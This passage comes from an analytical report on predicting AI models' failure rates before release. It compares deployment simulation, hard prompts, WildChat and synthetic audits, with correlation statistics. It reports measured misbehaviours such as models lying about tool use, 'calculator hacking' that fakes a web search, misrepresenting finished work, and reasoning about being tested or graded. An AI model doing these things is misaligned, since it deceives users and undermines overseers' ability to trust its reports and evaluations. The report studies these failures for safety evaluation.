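Three of the six misses behind the 54% were ties. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so Challenging Prompts forecast no change each time, while the real rate of extremist content changed by a factor of 2.5 to 18. Without extremism, the simulation gets nine of ten forecasts right and Challenging Prompts gets seven. The two cases that still separate them both concern help with violent wrongdoing. Counting the ties as misses is fair, because a test on which every model gets full marks is useless for forecasting. But the gap between the two methods comes from only two categories of content, so 54% is not a precise estimate of how badly hard prompts predict.

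When the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5, neither method was much use. The simulation got the direction of the change right in 8 of 14 cases, and Challenging Prompts did in 9.

### How close the rates were

Across 60 pairs of category and deployment, forecast and real rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7.

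Most of this correlation comes from the fact that some failures are always common and others always rare, so assuming that nothing changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 predicts GPT-5.4's rates almost as well. Across GPT-5.4's 20 categories, the correlation with the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. The median error is about 1.5-fold for both.

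Some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts show how differently the two approaches fail. The rates are incidents per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2's real rate (the "no change" forecast) | Simulation's forecast | GPT-5.4's real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
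| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The simulation predicted a threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly, which no one could have done from the old rate. But it forecast that fabricated facts would halve, and they became more common. The 21-fold underestimate was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something.

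Williams and colleagues preregistered the hypothesis that their forecasts would beat "no change" overall, and the data didn't support it (p = 0.66). Their test scores a forecast by the probability it gave to the number of failures that occurred, which gives common failures the most weight. The result therefore depended heavily on three of the 20 categories. The simulation's gain on lying about tools nearly cancelled its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining deficit.

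The simulation's forecast was closer than a forecast of "no change" for eight of the 11 categories whose rate moved by at least 1.5 times, but for only three of the other nine. Looking only at the first group favors the simulation, because a "no change" forecast is wrong by at least 1.5 times in every category that moved that much. The researchers could also sort the categories this way only after they knew the outcomes. Before a release, a developer has only the simulation's forecast and can't yet know whether a predicted change is real, like the one for lying about tools, or false, like the fall in fabricated facts.

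The simulation predicted real rates better than Challenging Prompts did, though not decisively. A hard test can't give a real-world rate directly, so for each category Williams and colleagues fitted a line relating three earlier models' test scores to their real rates, then used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. The simulation was closer for six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers had fixed an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes, and they say the result should not count as confirmatory. Each line was also based on very few points. GPT-5.4 failed none of the test prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so the projected rate was 0.7 incidents per 100,000 replies, compared with a real rate of 11.4.

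### New kinds of failure

A forecast can only cover failures that are already on the list, so Williams and colleagues also tested whether the audit would find new ones. They ran it retrospectively on simulated conversations with GPT-5.1, the model that introduced calculator hacking, and it found the behaviour. For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and an audit of roughly 700,000 real replies found none.

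That threshold assumes that the audit detects every new behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample. A behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of replies would appear about 20 times on average in 700,000 replies, and very rarely fewer than ten times. It is harder to say whether the audit would detect it, because the evidence comes from one known behaviour, calculator hacking, which was fairly common. OpenAI says that the simulations in its experiments can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

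### Wrong conversations or the wrong environment

The largest errors in the GPT-5.4 forecasts came more from the simulated environment than from the use of GPT-5.2's conversations. To separate the two sources, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own past conversations. That run has the right mix of conversations, so any gap between its failure rate and the real one must come from the simulated environment. The gap between that run and the original forecast comes from the conversations, because only the conversations differ.

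The two errors sometimes pointed in opposite directions and partly cancelled. Williams and colleagues suspect that the environment error came mainly from a technical difference between the software that produced the simulated replies and the software behind ChatGPT. They say they have since addressed this difference. If they are right about the cause, an evaluator can use authentic conversations and still get a rate badly wrong because of how she runs the model.

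OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report for the next model, reports that the company's estimates still sometimes have significant biases, which are visible when GPT-5.4 replays its own traffic and gets different rates. It adds that the forecasts describe the model alone, without filters and other safeguards, so OpenAI expected the real product to break its policies less often than forecast.

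The live failure rate also changes over time. Williams and colleagues tracked failure rates weekly and found that, in the typical category, the rate varied more within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, though the largest shifts came with new models. OpenAI updated ChatGPT's system prompt and made other adjustments during these periods, so it is unknown how much of the weekly variation came from users. A score can therefore match the live rate one month and miss it the next, even if the model hasn't changed.

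Tools make the environment much harder to reproduce. A coding agent may call hundreds of them in one session, and an unreleased model can't safely be tested on live systems. Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff had used the company's coding assistant, Codex, and had another model simulate the tools. That model could see the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. With these resources, the realism win rate of the simulated sessions rose from 11.6% to 49.5%, which is close to chance. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its misbehaviour rates were also close to the real ones.

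That check shows that the environment was good, but it doesn't compare a forecast with a later outcome. OpenAI has nevertheless begun to rely on the approach. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the losing test says about synthetic prompts

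OpenAI did not test synthetic prompts in its forecasting comparison. The only conventional test it included was Challenging Prompts, which also consists of real conversations. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* described the method as using real conversations instead of synthetic test questions, so readers could easily conclude that OpenAI had tested synthetic prompts as forecasters and that they had performed poorly.

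OpenAI chose the test prompts for their difficulty and warns that error rates on them don't represent average traffic. GPT-5.1 gave unsafe replies to 4.1% of the prompts on violent wrongdoing, about 200 times its real rate of such replies in ChatGPT. The two rates also moved in opposite directions. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the rate on the test more than doubled, while the real rate fell by almost half. A model can get worse on the conversations that earlier models handled badly while improving on ordinary ones, which are far more common.

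A selected set can also give a lot of weight to one unusual type of request. GPT-5.5 appeared to do clearly worse than GPT-5.4 on hate, with safe replies falling from 94.3% to 86.8%. OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow.

Selection can ruin a forecast even when every prompt is authentic, but this doesn't settle whether generated operator prompts forecast well. Williams and colleagues considered Challenging Prompts a strong baseline because its prompts come from real traffic, but it collects the hardest conversations, which earlier models failed. A model asked for 200 ordinary customer-service prompts isn't selecting for such failures, so its prompts could be closer to everyday use even if their wording is wrong. PropensityBench and most of Petri's seeds are more like Challenging Prompts because they aim to provoke failures, so the warning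 about selection applies more directly to them.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card has a section on forecasting changes in disallowed content with deployment simulation, and OpenAI still reports Challenging Prompts alongside it. Keeping both tests is reasonable because the hard prompts help find failures to fix, as long as readers don't treat their scores as rates in deployed traffic.

### How often models take real traffic for a test

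Another possible advantage of deployment simulation is that the conversations don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 label transcripts as tests or real use. They also monitored the written reasoning behind the replies, which GPT-5.2 had generated too. One monitor searched for statements that the model was in an alignment test, meaning a test for misbehaviour such as scheming. Another searched for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone might grade or monitor the reply.

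| Measure | Conventional tests | Real ChatGPT traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript judged to be a test | 98.9% to 100% | 5.38% |
| Model mentions being in an alignment test | 1.20% to 26.80% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76.0% | 0.12% |

According to OpenAI, the judge labeled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, and the other two measures were within a factor of 2.6 of their values in real traffic. The few real conversations that the judge mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

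The top row shows what GPT-5.2 can recognise when asked, and the other two show what it mentions unprompted, at far lower rates. The monitors also judged that such reasoning influenced the model's decisions more often in the alignment tests than in the simulated conversations.

The 98.9% figure can't be applied to generated operator prompts. The conventional tests were coding benchmarks, competition mathematics, questions from OpenAI's own work, and scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming or cheating. The judge relied largely on obvious formatting cues, such as exam-style questions or an instruction to produce a file called solution.py. A generated prompt for a furniture shop's support chat has neither. It may contain other giveaways, as the low realism win rates of Petri audits suggest, but nobody has measured a comparable rate for such prompts.

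This kind of reasoning also appears occasionally in real traffic. In an earlier post on metagaming, OpenAI reported that human reviewers had confirmed it in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies and 0.01% of internal Codex conversations. According to a reply in an online discussion of the paper by Williams and colleagues, tool errors and unexpected file changes can trigger it in both real and simulated sessions. A test in which it never appeared would therefore differ slightly from deployment.

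In 10.3 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.2's reasoning included a statement that it was being tested. The simulation forecast that this rate would fall to 2.7 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 2.2.

### WildChat as a substitute for private traffic

Outside researchers lack OpenAI's logs but can use WildChat, a public collection of about one million conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues regenerated the last reply in 100,000 of them with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, then compared the failure rates with those in current ChatGPT traffic. The WildChat rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for rates from recent private conversations.

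That result is surprisingly good for conversations two to three years old. The people in WildChat were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free public service, and many of their exchanges were slight. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), OpenAI's companion post on WildChat, used a sample in which about 67% of conversations had no more than two user messages and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on the old conversations at a rate similar to that in its real deployment, although the behaviour didn't exist when people wrote them. The failure came from the model, and ordinary questions were enough to trigger it.

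Outside researchers usually can't see a model's private reasoning, so both versions also report how accurate the forecasts are when the grader can't see it. For the misalignment categories, the paper reports an average error of 2.5-fold with the reasoning and 3.1-fold without it, while the post reports larger errors of 3.6-fold and 4.0-fold. Sheahan and Carroll explain that their figures can differ because they added o3 and GPT-5 to the paper's three models. In both versions, hiding the reasoning made the forecasts less accurate on average, though the difference wasn't statistically significant in the paper. The effect was much larger for some failures than for others, and the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, where a model presents a guess as fact.

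A single forecast can also be much further off than the average. Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of WildChat's forecasts fell within 1.04 orders of magnitude of the real rate, a factor of 11. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65. Someone using WildChat can tell common failures from rare ones, but would struggle to tell whether a failure happens once in 1,000 replies or once in 5,000.

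The forecasts were worst for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and misrepresenting finished work. They describe the raw errors in these categories as about 37 times larger than in the rest. That number can't use the same kind of average as the 3.6-fold error, which covers eight misalignment categories including these six, because a typical error of 37-fold or more in the six would put the average over all eight far above 3.6. A few extreme ratios may dominate the 37-fold figure, since a forecast close to zero can make the ratio almost arbitrarily large. Larger errors in these categories are still believable, because short chats from 2023 contain little of the tool use in which such failures occur.

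For the customer-support client, WildChat's source is probably a bigger problem than its age, because its conversations come from people using a general chatbot. These conversations can show how models treat ordinary users, but not what happens when an airline's prompt forbids quoting a refund and a customer insists on one.

### The traffic that nobody has compared

The same limitation applies to OpenAI's private data. For the ChatGPT forecasts, Williams and colleagues excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, Codex, conversations with attached files, and traffic from the API, the programming interface through which companies build on OpenAI's models. Most operator prompts are in the API and enterprise traffic. The remaining conversations came from a product in which OpenAI is the operator. More than a million conversations are a large sample of users, but they provide almost no information about how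 failure rates vary between operators' prompts.

As of early October 2026, no developer appears to have published a forecast checked against API traffic. Results from ChatGPT are not a reliable substitute. When Anthropic tested OpenAI's models through the public API, it cautioned that many of its findings would not carry over to ChatGPT, which can add its own instructions and safety filters. A bank's product can also add its own, so a forecast that holds for ChatGPT could fail there.

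Operators could run the comparison themselves, because they have both the prompt and the conversations. The client choosing between models A and B could take last month's support chats, keep its own system prompt, and have each model write the next reply. After switching to the better model, it could grade the new chats to see how accurate the forecast was. Repeating the replay with a generated prompt would show how much the substitution reduces the forecast's accuracy.

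The nearest published work from an operator is about screening out bad versions of an agent, not forecasting live scores. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank tests its customer-service agents before release. The agent runs in a staging version with the same tool definitions as the live product, but the tools return invented, correctly formatted data. A batch of 100 simulated conversations takes under ten minutes. The tests caught failed tool calls and, in one case, a server set up without the component that reads those calls. Nubank still bases its deployment decisions on what happens with real customers. Such screening can be useful even if its failure rates are far from the live ones, provided that customers would have met the faults it finds.

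## Whether models keep their order

A client choosing between two models most needs to know whether the one that scores safer under generated prompts also scores safer under real operator prompts. No published study appears to have ranked the same models under both kinds of prompt with everything else unchanged. The closest evidence in safety compares Petri's synthetic audits with real user conversations, and human-written configurations with templated ones.

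### Reading a rank correlation

Kendall's tau depends on how many pairs of models change order. Spearman's rho depends on how far each model moves. If d is the number of places that a model moves between two rankings of n models, and there are no ties, then

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Both measures are 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. Suppose a synthetic test ranks five models, from safest to least safe, as A, B, C, D, E. The table shows three orders the same models might have under real prompts.

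| Order under real prompts | Pairs reversed | Tau | Rho |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, E, D | 2 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| B, C, A, D, E | 2 of 10 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C, B, A, D, E | 3 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The top two rows have the same tau but different rhos. In the second row, model A falls two places, and rho squares the distance each model moves, so one long move counts for more than several short ones.

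With so few models, a high rho can easily arise by chance. Of the 120 possible orders of five models, 21 have a rho of at least 0.6 with any given ranking, so two unrelated tests would agree at least that well 17.5% of the time. Only a perfect match would be significant at the usual 5% level in a two-sided test. *RSI Arena* (2026), which compares benchmark scores with people's ratings of ten models, treats any rho between −0.65 and 0.65 as possibly due to chance.

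Correlations measured on only a few models can be misleading. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety scores on seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. On 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

### Synthetic audits against real conversations

The best evidence that rankings carry over comes from Sheahan and Carroll at OpenAI. They had 15 models from four developers reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and used GPT-5.4 Thinking to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. They gave the judge no list of failures to look for, because developers disagree about what content to allow. A model's score was the share of its replies that the judge flagged.

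They then compared this ranking with Petri scores from a chart in a January 2026 essay by Jan Leike of Anthropic. For the eleven models that appeared in both, the two rankings had a rho of 0.973 and put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order, which gives a tau of 0.93. If there were no ties, one model must have moved two places and two others one place each, while the remaining eight stayed where they were.

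The WildChat and Petri rankings agree surprisingly closely, given how little the two tests have in common. Petri's invented scenarios test for serious misbehaviour such as deception or resistance to oversight, while the WildChat conversations are mostly short and ordinary. Switching from WildChat to Petri changed the ranking about as little as switching judges did. When Sheahan and Carroll repeated the WildChat test with o3 as the judge, the new ranking of the 15 models had a rho of 0.971 with the old one and reversed the order of 5 of the 105 pairs.

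They suggest two explanations for the agreement between WildChat and Petri scores. WildChat may measure safety broadly, so that models that behave well in ordinary chats also behave well in high-stakes situations. Or Petri's overall scores may depend heavily on ordinary failures, such as going along with too much, refusing the wrong requests, inventing facts or following instructions unreliably. In that case, both tests mainly measure how well a model behaves in general, and their agreement is weak evidence about the rare, serious failures that Petri's scenarios are designed to test.

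Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. One way to find out would be to compare the WildChat ranking with Petri's scores for single behaviours, such as deception or self-preservation. If ordinary failures drive Petri's overall score, the WildChat ranking should agree less with these scores than with the overall one.

Neither explanation gives the client much assurance about its own rules, because the comparison is between synthetic scenarios and real user conversations, and neither includes real operator prompts. A model could rank near the top of both tests and still fail to follow a prompt with 40 rules.

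Some models may also be mismatched, because some points on Leike's chart had no labels and Sheahan and Carroll inferred the models' names from their release dates. They also found similar trends over time in the two sets of scores. If newer models usually do better on both tests, a point matched to the wrong model from the same month would still rank about where expected, so the mistake would be hard to notice. A shared trend alone could also produce much of the agreement, since any two tests on which newer models do better will rank old and new models similarly.

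The researchers acknowledge that the judge may have favoured OpenAI's models because it shares policies and safety training with them. Repeating the test with o3 as the judge doesn't rule this out, since o3 is also an OpenAI model. But a strong bias should have lowered the agreement with Petri's scores, unless those scores had a similar bias.

### Close competitors

A client usually chooses from a shortlist of models with similar safety scores. A high rho across models with widely varying scores is weak evidence that the shortlisted models will keep their order under real prompts.

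Suppose eleven models consist of five sets of twins, each with two almost equally safe models, and one model on its own. The safety gaps between the sets are large. A test that orders the twins in each set at random but orders all the other pairs correctly will reverse 2.5 of the 55 pairs of models on average. Its expected rho is 0.977, slightly higher than the agreement between Petri and WildChat, even though the test is useless for choosing between twins.

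The actual result may be better than that. If one model moved two places, nine of the ten pairs of neighbours in Petri's ranking kept their order on WildChat, which would be unlikely if the order of neighbours were random. However, neighbours in a ranking can have very different scores, so this doesn't show that the tests agree on models with nearly equal scores. Among only the three models that changed places, rho is −0.5, so an evaluator choosing between them would have got conflicting rankings from the two tests, even though the tests agreed almost perfectly overall.

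Sheahan and Carroll also compared models that were more alike and found weaker agreement. For each kind of failure, they ranked five OpenAI reasoning models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, by how often the failure occurred in deployed ChatGPT traffic and again by how often it occurred on WildChat. The average rho between the two rankings was 0.57 over 18 kinds of failure. That is close to the value in the bottom row of the five-model table, where the first and third models have swapped places.

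An average rho of 0.57 over 18 categories is very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.00002), so WildChat contains information about which model fails more often in a particular way. But a rho of that size in any single category would be weak evidence. WildChat's rates were also often wrong by a factor of two or three. If one model fails 1.5 times as often as another, errors of that size are easily enough to reverse their order when the errors differ between the two models.

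The drop from 0.973 to 0.57 probably has other causes besides the models' similarity. A total over all failures averages out errors that remain in a single category, and rare failures leave very few incidents to rank by. A failure with a rate of 0.001% is expected once in 100,000 conversations. The ranking by category also had to match the models' behaviour in a real product, which is a harder standard than matching another test. Both sides of that comparison used user conversations, so it provides no direct evidence about operator prompts either.

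### Configurations written by people and by template

Zhang and colleagues' two test sets come closer to operator prompts, because their configurations go into the system prompt. People wrote the five configurations in CoSApien, while the eight in CoSAlign-Test came from templates. No product used any of them, so comparing the two sets means comparing two kinds of invented operator prompt.

Zhang and colleagues report results on both sets for four set-ups, all based on Llama 3.1 8B. They trained one with their own method and left the other three without that training. Of those three, one had five worked examples in its prompt and no filter, and the other two had a filter that replaced unsafe replies with refusals. In the "own filter" set-up, the model checked its own replies, while the "perfect filter" used the same verdicts as the test's grader. The table gives their CoSA-Scores (higher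 is better). "Familiar" configurations are those the trained model saw in training.

| Set-up | CoSApien | CoSAlign-Test, familiar | CoSAlign-Test, new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to follow configurations | 0.597 | 0.408 | 0.293 |
| Perfect filter | 0.580 | 0.306 | 0.230 |
| Own filter | 0.402 | 0.164 | 0.113 |
| Five worked examples | 0.363 | 0.215 | 0.152 |

The paper doesn't calculate rank agreement, but these scores give a rho of 0.8 and a tau of 0.67 (own calculation). Only the bottom two set-ups change places, and the result is the same for familiar and new configurations. Scores are considerably higher on CoSApien, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its less risky requests, since CoSAlign-Test's requests come from attempts to provoke harmful replies.

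This is weak evidence that templated configurations preserve a ranking. Four of the 24 possible orders of four set-ups agree at least this well, so chance would produce this result one time in six. At least one of the five matching pairs was also certain to match, because a perfect filter can't score lower than an imperfect one applied to the same replies. The set-ups are also variants of one small model, not competing products.

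Even the one reversal is hard to interpret. On CoSApien, the perfect filter left 64.5% of replies both helpful and safe, the same share as the set-up with five worked examples. On CoSAlign-Test, it left 38.3%, which matches a version without worked examples rather than the five-example version (36.5%). The filter therefore seems to have been applied to replies from different set-ups in the two tests. If so, the bottom two set-ups may have changed places because one of them differed between the tests, regardless of any effect of the configurations. The tests also used different graders, people for CoSApien and GPT-4o for CoSAlign-Test.

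### Generated questions outside safety

Researchers have compared generated and human-written tests more directly in areas other than safety. This work is only an analogy, because it uses questions with right answers rather than operator prompts or refusals. But it shows how a ranking of models can change when a language model writes the test.

Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025), in *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, recreated parts of two reading tests. CondaQA's questions are about what follows from a negated statement, and DROP's are about quantities, such as how much longer one event lasted than another. GPT-4 Turbo wrote new questions about Wikipedia passages, using instructions the researchers had revised many times. The researchers kept only questions that one of them judged valid and that at least two of three people answered the same way. Five models then took the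 human-written and generated versions. The CondaQA figures are percentages of correct answers, and the DROP figures measure how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

| Model | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated | DROP, human | DROP, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.0 | 81.4 | 50.5 | 74.6 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.7 | 79.7 | 59.3 | 81.8 |
| o3-mini | 72.4 | 83.1 | 74.3 | 90.9 |
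| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70.7 | 76.3 | 57.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8 | 84.1 | 61.7 | 84.8 |

On these scores, the generated versions were easier for every model. The order of the models was identical on DROP (rho = 1), but on CondaQA, GPT-4o went from last to first and rho was −0.3 (own calculations from the published scores). On a stricter CondaQA score, which requires correct answers about a passage and three edited versions of it, Llama 3.3 went from first to last.

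The models kept their order on DROP, where their gains were similar relative to the gaps between them. They gained between 17 and 24 points, and the best and worst were 24 points apart on the human version. On CondaQA, the gains ranged from 0.4 points for Llama 3.3 to 14.3 for GPT-4o, while the best and worst models were only 11 points apart. Some of the CondaQA rankings may be due to chance, since the models were within eight points of one another on the generated version and the people in the study answered only about 400 generated questions across both tests.

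Checking the quality of the questions would not have revealed the problem. Gill and colleagues asked 16 researchers and doctoral students in language processing, who often preferred the generated edits to the human ones because the generated edits followed the guidelines more closely. Similarly, an expert reviewing operator prompts may find every generated customer-service prompt plausible even if the set ranks models differently than real prompts do. Jia and colleagues' annotators found most of the generated scenarios in that study plausible.

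### What was varied

*Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?* (van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx, 2025) tested systems that look up passages in a collection of documents and give them to a language model to answer a question. It ranked versions of these systems that differed by one of two kinds of change, and synthetic questions worked much better for one kind than for the other. Two of the four collections came from the software company Pega, with real questions that people had asked its internal assistants. GPT-4o wrote the synthetic questions from the same documents.

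One experiment kept the language model fixed and varied only the retriever, the part that finds the passages. The retriever returned one, five or ten passages, or ten with no minimum relevance. These four settings ranked similarly on generated and human questions, with moderate to high agreement on most measures. The average tau was 0.84 when the researchers scored answers by their overlap with short word sequences in a reference answer. It was 0.67 when they scored answers by similarity in meaning, which is equivalent to reversing one of the six pairs of settings.

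Even here, the average tau was only 0.08 for context precision, which measures how well the retriever ranks relevant passages. The top passage was usually enough to answer a generated question, so all the settings scored well. Human questions were often vaguer, and the setting that returned a single passage did clearly worse on them in most collections.

In the other experiment, the retriever stayed the same and the language model varied among five: GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and a small Llama model. This time the rankings often disagreed, and tau was low or negative for several combinations of measure and collection. This result is less favourable for the client, who is choosing between two language models, A and B.

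van Elburg and colleagues suggest that the generated questions were a different task, being simpler and more specific, and that style played a part. With one language model throughout, all the answers had a similar style, so changing the questions affected every system in much the same way. Different models write differently, and a change in the questions or reference answers can suit one model's style more than another's. The retriever settings were also easy to rank, because more passages generally gave better answers on both kinds of question.

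GPT-4o may also have had an advantage on questions it wrote itself, but models don't always benefit in this way. In Gill and colleagues' study, GPT-4 Turbo wrote the CondaQA questions but fell from second place on the human version to fourth on the generated one. GPT-4o, from the same developer, made a large gain. Related models may therefore still have an advantage when an evaluator excludes the generator from the ranking, although one example can't show how common this is.

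The best agreement comes from *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025), in which language models wrote questions from passages that already had human-written ones. In one comparison, which pooled multiple-choice questions from five generators, accuracy on the generated and human questions had a Pearson correlation of 0.74. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, so it can be high even if one test is 20 points easier for every model. This correlation covers every combination of model and dataset, so some of it may reflect differences in difficulty between datasets rather than in ability between models.

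When models were ranked by their average scores, rho was 0.91. It fell to 0.61 when the questions were open-ended, although Pearson's correlation hardly changed (0.72). Multiple-choice questions allow only a few answers, which leaves less room for differences in style and for a judge's preferences. Conversations with a shop's assistant are open-ended, so 0.61 is probably the more relevant figure.

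The choice of generator mattered at least as much. With multiple-choice questions, rho ranged from 0.25 for questions written by Llama 3.2 3B to 0.92 for those written by Llama 4 Maverick. More capable generators didn't reliably produce higher correlations. GPT-4.1's questions reached 0.80 in multiple-choice form but only 0.43 when open-ended, while the much smaller Gemma 3 27B's reached 0.88 and 0.85. An evaluator who tried only one generator could have concluded that generated questions were almost perfect for ranking models or nearly useless, depending on the generator.

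GPT-4.1 mini failed in another way, by putting so much detail into its questions that nearly every model scored close to 100%. Rho was still 0.75, but the differences between models were tiny, and the Pearson correlation was only 0.28. Majurski and Matuszek found that long questions were generally easier, perhaps because the extra detail points a model towards the answer. Generated operator prompts might have the same weakness if they spell out what to do in a case that a real prompt leaves vague.

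The method also worked fairly well on harder material. Majurski and Matuszek replaced the questions in six subjects of MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, with ones that a model wrote from open textbooks, and obtained a rho of 0.83 with the original. They checked 120 of the new questions by hand and found nine with an error in the question or the answer. Such errors have little effect on a ranking if they lower every model's score equally, but a few could change the order of two models that are a point or two apart.

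These studies suggest that model rankings agree best when the models differ greatly and the generated task closely matches the human one. Agreement falls when the generated version is so easy that scores bunch together, or when its style suits some models better than others. A refusal test with clearly harmful requests and very different models should therefore be more likely to give the same ranking under generated and real operator prompts than a test of how two leading models apply a shop's refund policy.

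### How far ordinary safety tests agree

A rank correlation between scores under synthetic and real prompts is hard to interpret without a point of comparison, because even two established safety tests don't rank models identically. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) provides one in its audit of 21 open-weight models (its results table lists 22) on several sets of user prompts. Two of these sets, OR-Bench and XSTest, each contain both harmful requests and harmless ones that look risky. The audit compares user messages, not system prompts.

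Across the 22 listed models, the rank correlation (rho) between OR-Bench and XSTest is about 0.76 for false refusals and 0.87 for harmful replies to harmful requests (own calculation from the published rates). A good part of the disagreement on false refusals comes from Airavata 7B. It refused 40.7% of OR-Bench's harmless requests, more than any other model, but only 1.6% of XSTest's, which put it among the ten least likely to refuse. Without it, rho for false refusals is 0.84. On harmful replies, half the models tie at zero on XSTest, so the test can't rank them against each other.

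Replacing generated operator prompts with real ones should change a ranking less than switching to a separate test of the same behaviour, since the requests and the grader can stay the same. A rho of 0.76 between the two kinds of prompt would therefore be disappointing, because the two separate tests in the audit agreed that well. This comparison holds only for a similar range of models. The audit's models ranged from old ones with 7 billion parameters to recent ones ten times that size, and the same two tests would probably agree less about a shortlist of close competitors.

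Tests that share only the label "safety" often agree much less closely. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They grouped the benchmarks by the concept each was meant to measure, such as bias or refusal. Within the safety groups, model rankings often correlated only weakly. Some benchmarks agreed more closely with others in the same format than with others on the same concept. Two tests can therefore agree partly because they share a format, such as multiple-choice questions, even if they measure different behaviours.

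Rankings agree even less for newer models acting as agents. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compares twelve models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on four tests. Kendall's W, which is 1 when several rankings are identical, was 0.10. That corresponds to an average rho of −0.2 between pairs of tests, so the rankings agreed no better than random ones. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the median correlation between agent-safety benchmarks was 0.22. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) found that three general safety suites ranked 26 small models very differently, although two tests with shorter, simpler prompts gave more stable results.

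Many of these tests measure different things, such as resistance to hidden instructions in a web page and willingness to help a criminal, and a model can be good at one and bad at the other. Low agreement between two tests therefore doesn't make either one wrong. But if a single broad safety trait were the main reason Petri and WildChat agree so well, other safety tests should agree better than they do. These results fit better with the more cautious explanation that the overall scores of Petri and WildChat both depend on common failures that a narrower test would leave out.

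In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, the rate of false refusals had almost no correlation with the rate of harmful replies across models (r = −0.03), so the ranking of models depends heavily on which score an evaluator uses. A model that refuses a lot can still be easy to misuse, and Airavata did badly on both measures on OR-Bench. Even if generated prompts preserve the order of models by false refusals, they may not preserve the order by harmful replies.

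The ranking by harmful replies also depends more on the judge than the ranking by false refusals does. Al Hasan and Biswas had two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B, grade the same replies. The two judges' false refusal rates correlated at 0.99, but their rates of harmful replies correlated at only 0.36, mostly because they treated partial help and replies with disclaimers differently. The paper reports that a person agreed with one judge on 47 of 50 disputed replies and with the other on 41. This is impossible if the judges disagreed on all 50, so the manual check can't settle which judge is better. An evaluator testing whether real operator prompts change the order of her models should use the same judge throughout, since a new judge could reorder them even if the prompts made no difference.

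## Failures that generated operator prompts tend to miss

A client who wants to fix its product before launch cares most about coverage, so the evaluator needs to know which failures would never occur under her 200 generated prompts.

Generated prompts miss a failure in this way if real operator prompts contain its cause, generated prompts lack that cause, and the cause changes what models do. The table labels each condition "measured" if someone counted or tested it in real products or a close experiment, "inferred" if it follows from evidence about something similar, and "conjectured" if it is plausible but untested.

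| Possible cause of failure | Real prompts contain it | Generated prompts lack it | It changes behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules that conflict or pile up | Measured for rule counts, inferred for conflicts | Conjectured | Measured for rule counts, inferred for conflicts |
| Permission for conduct the developer forbids | Measured | Conjectured | Measured |
| Ordinary lines with unforeseen effects | Measured in one product | Conjectured | Measured in one product |
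| Instructions that no longer fit the tools or data | Inferred | Inferred | Measured for broken tools, conjectured for outdated text |
| Languages and trades that generators rarely produce | Measured for languages, conjectured for trades | Conjectured | Measured for one trade, conjectured for languages |

The evidence is weakest on what generated prompts lack. Nobody appears to have counted how often these causes occur in a large set of generated prompts.

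### Operators who want what the developer forbids

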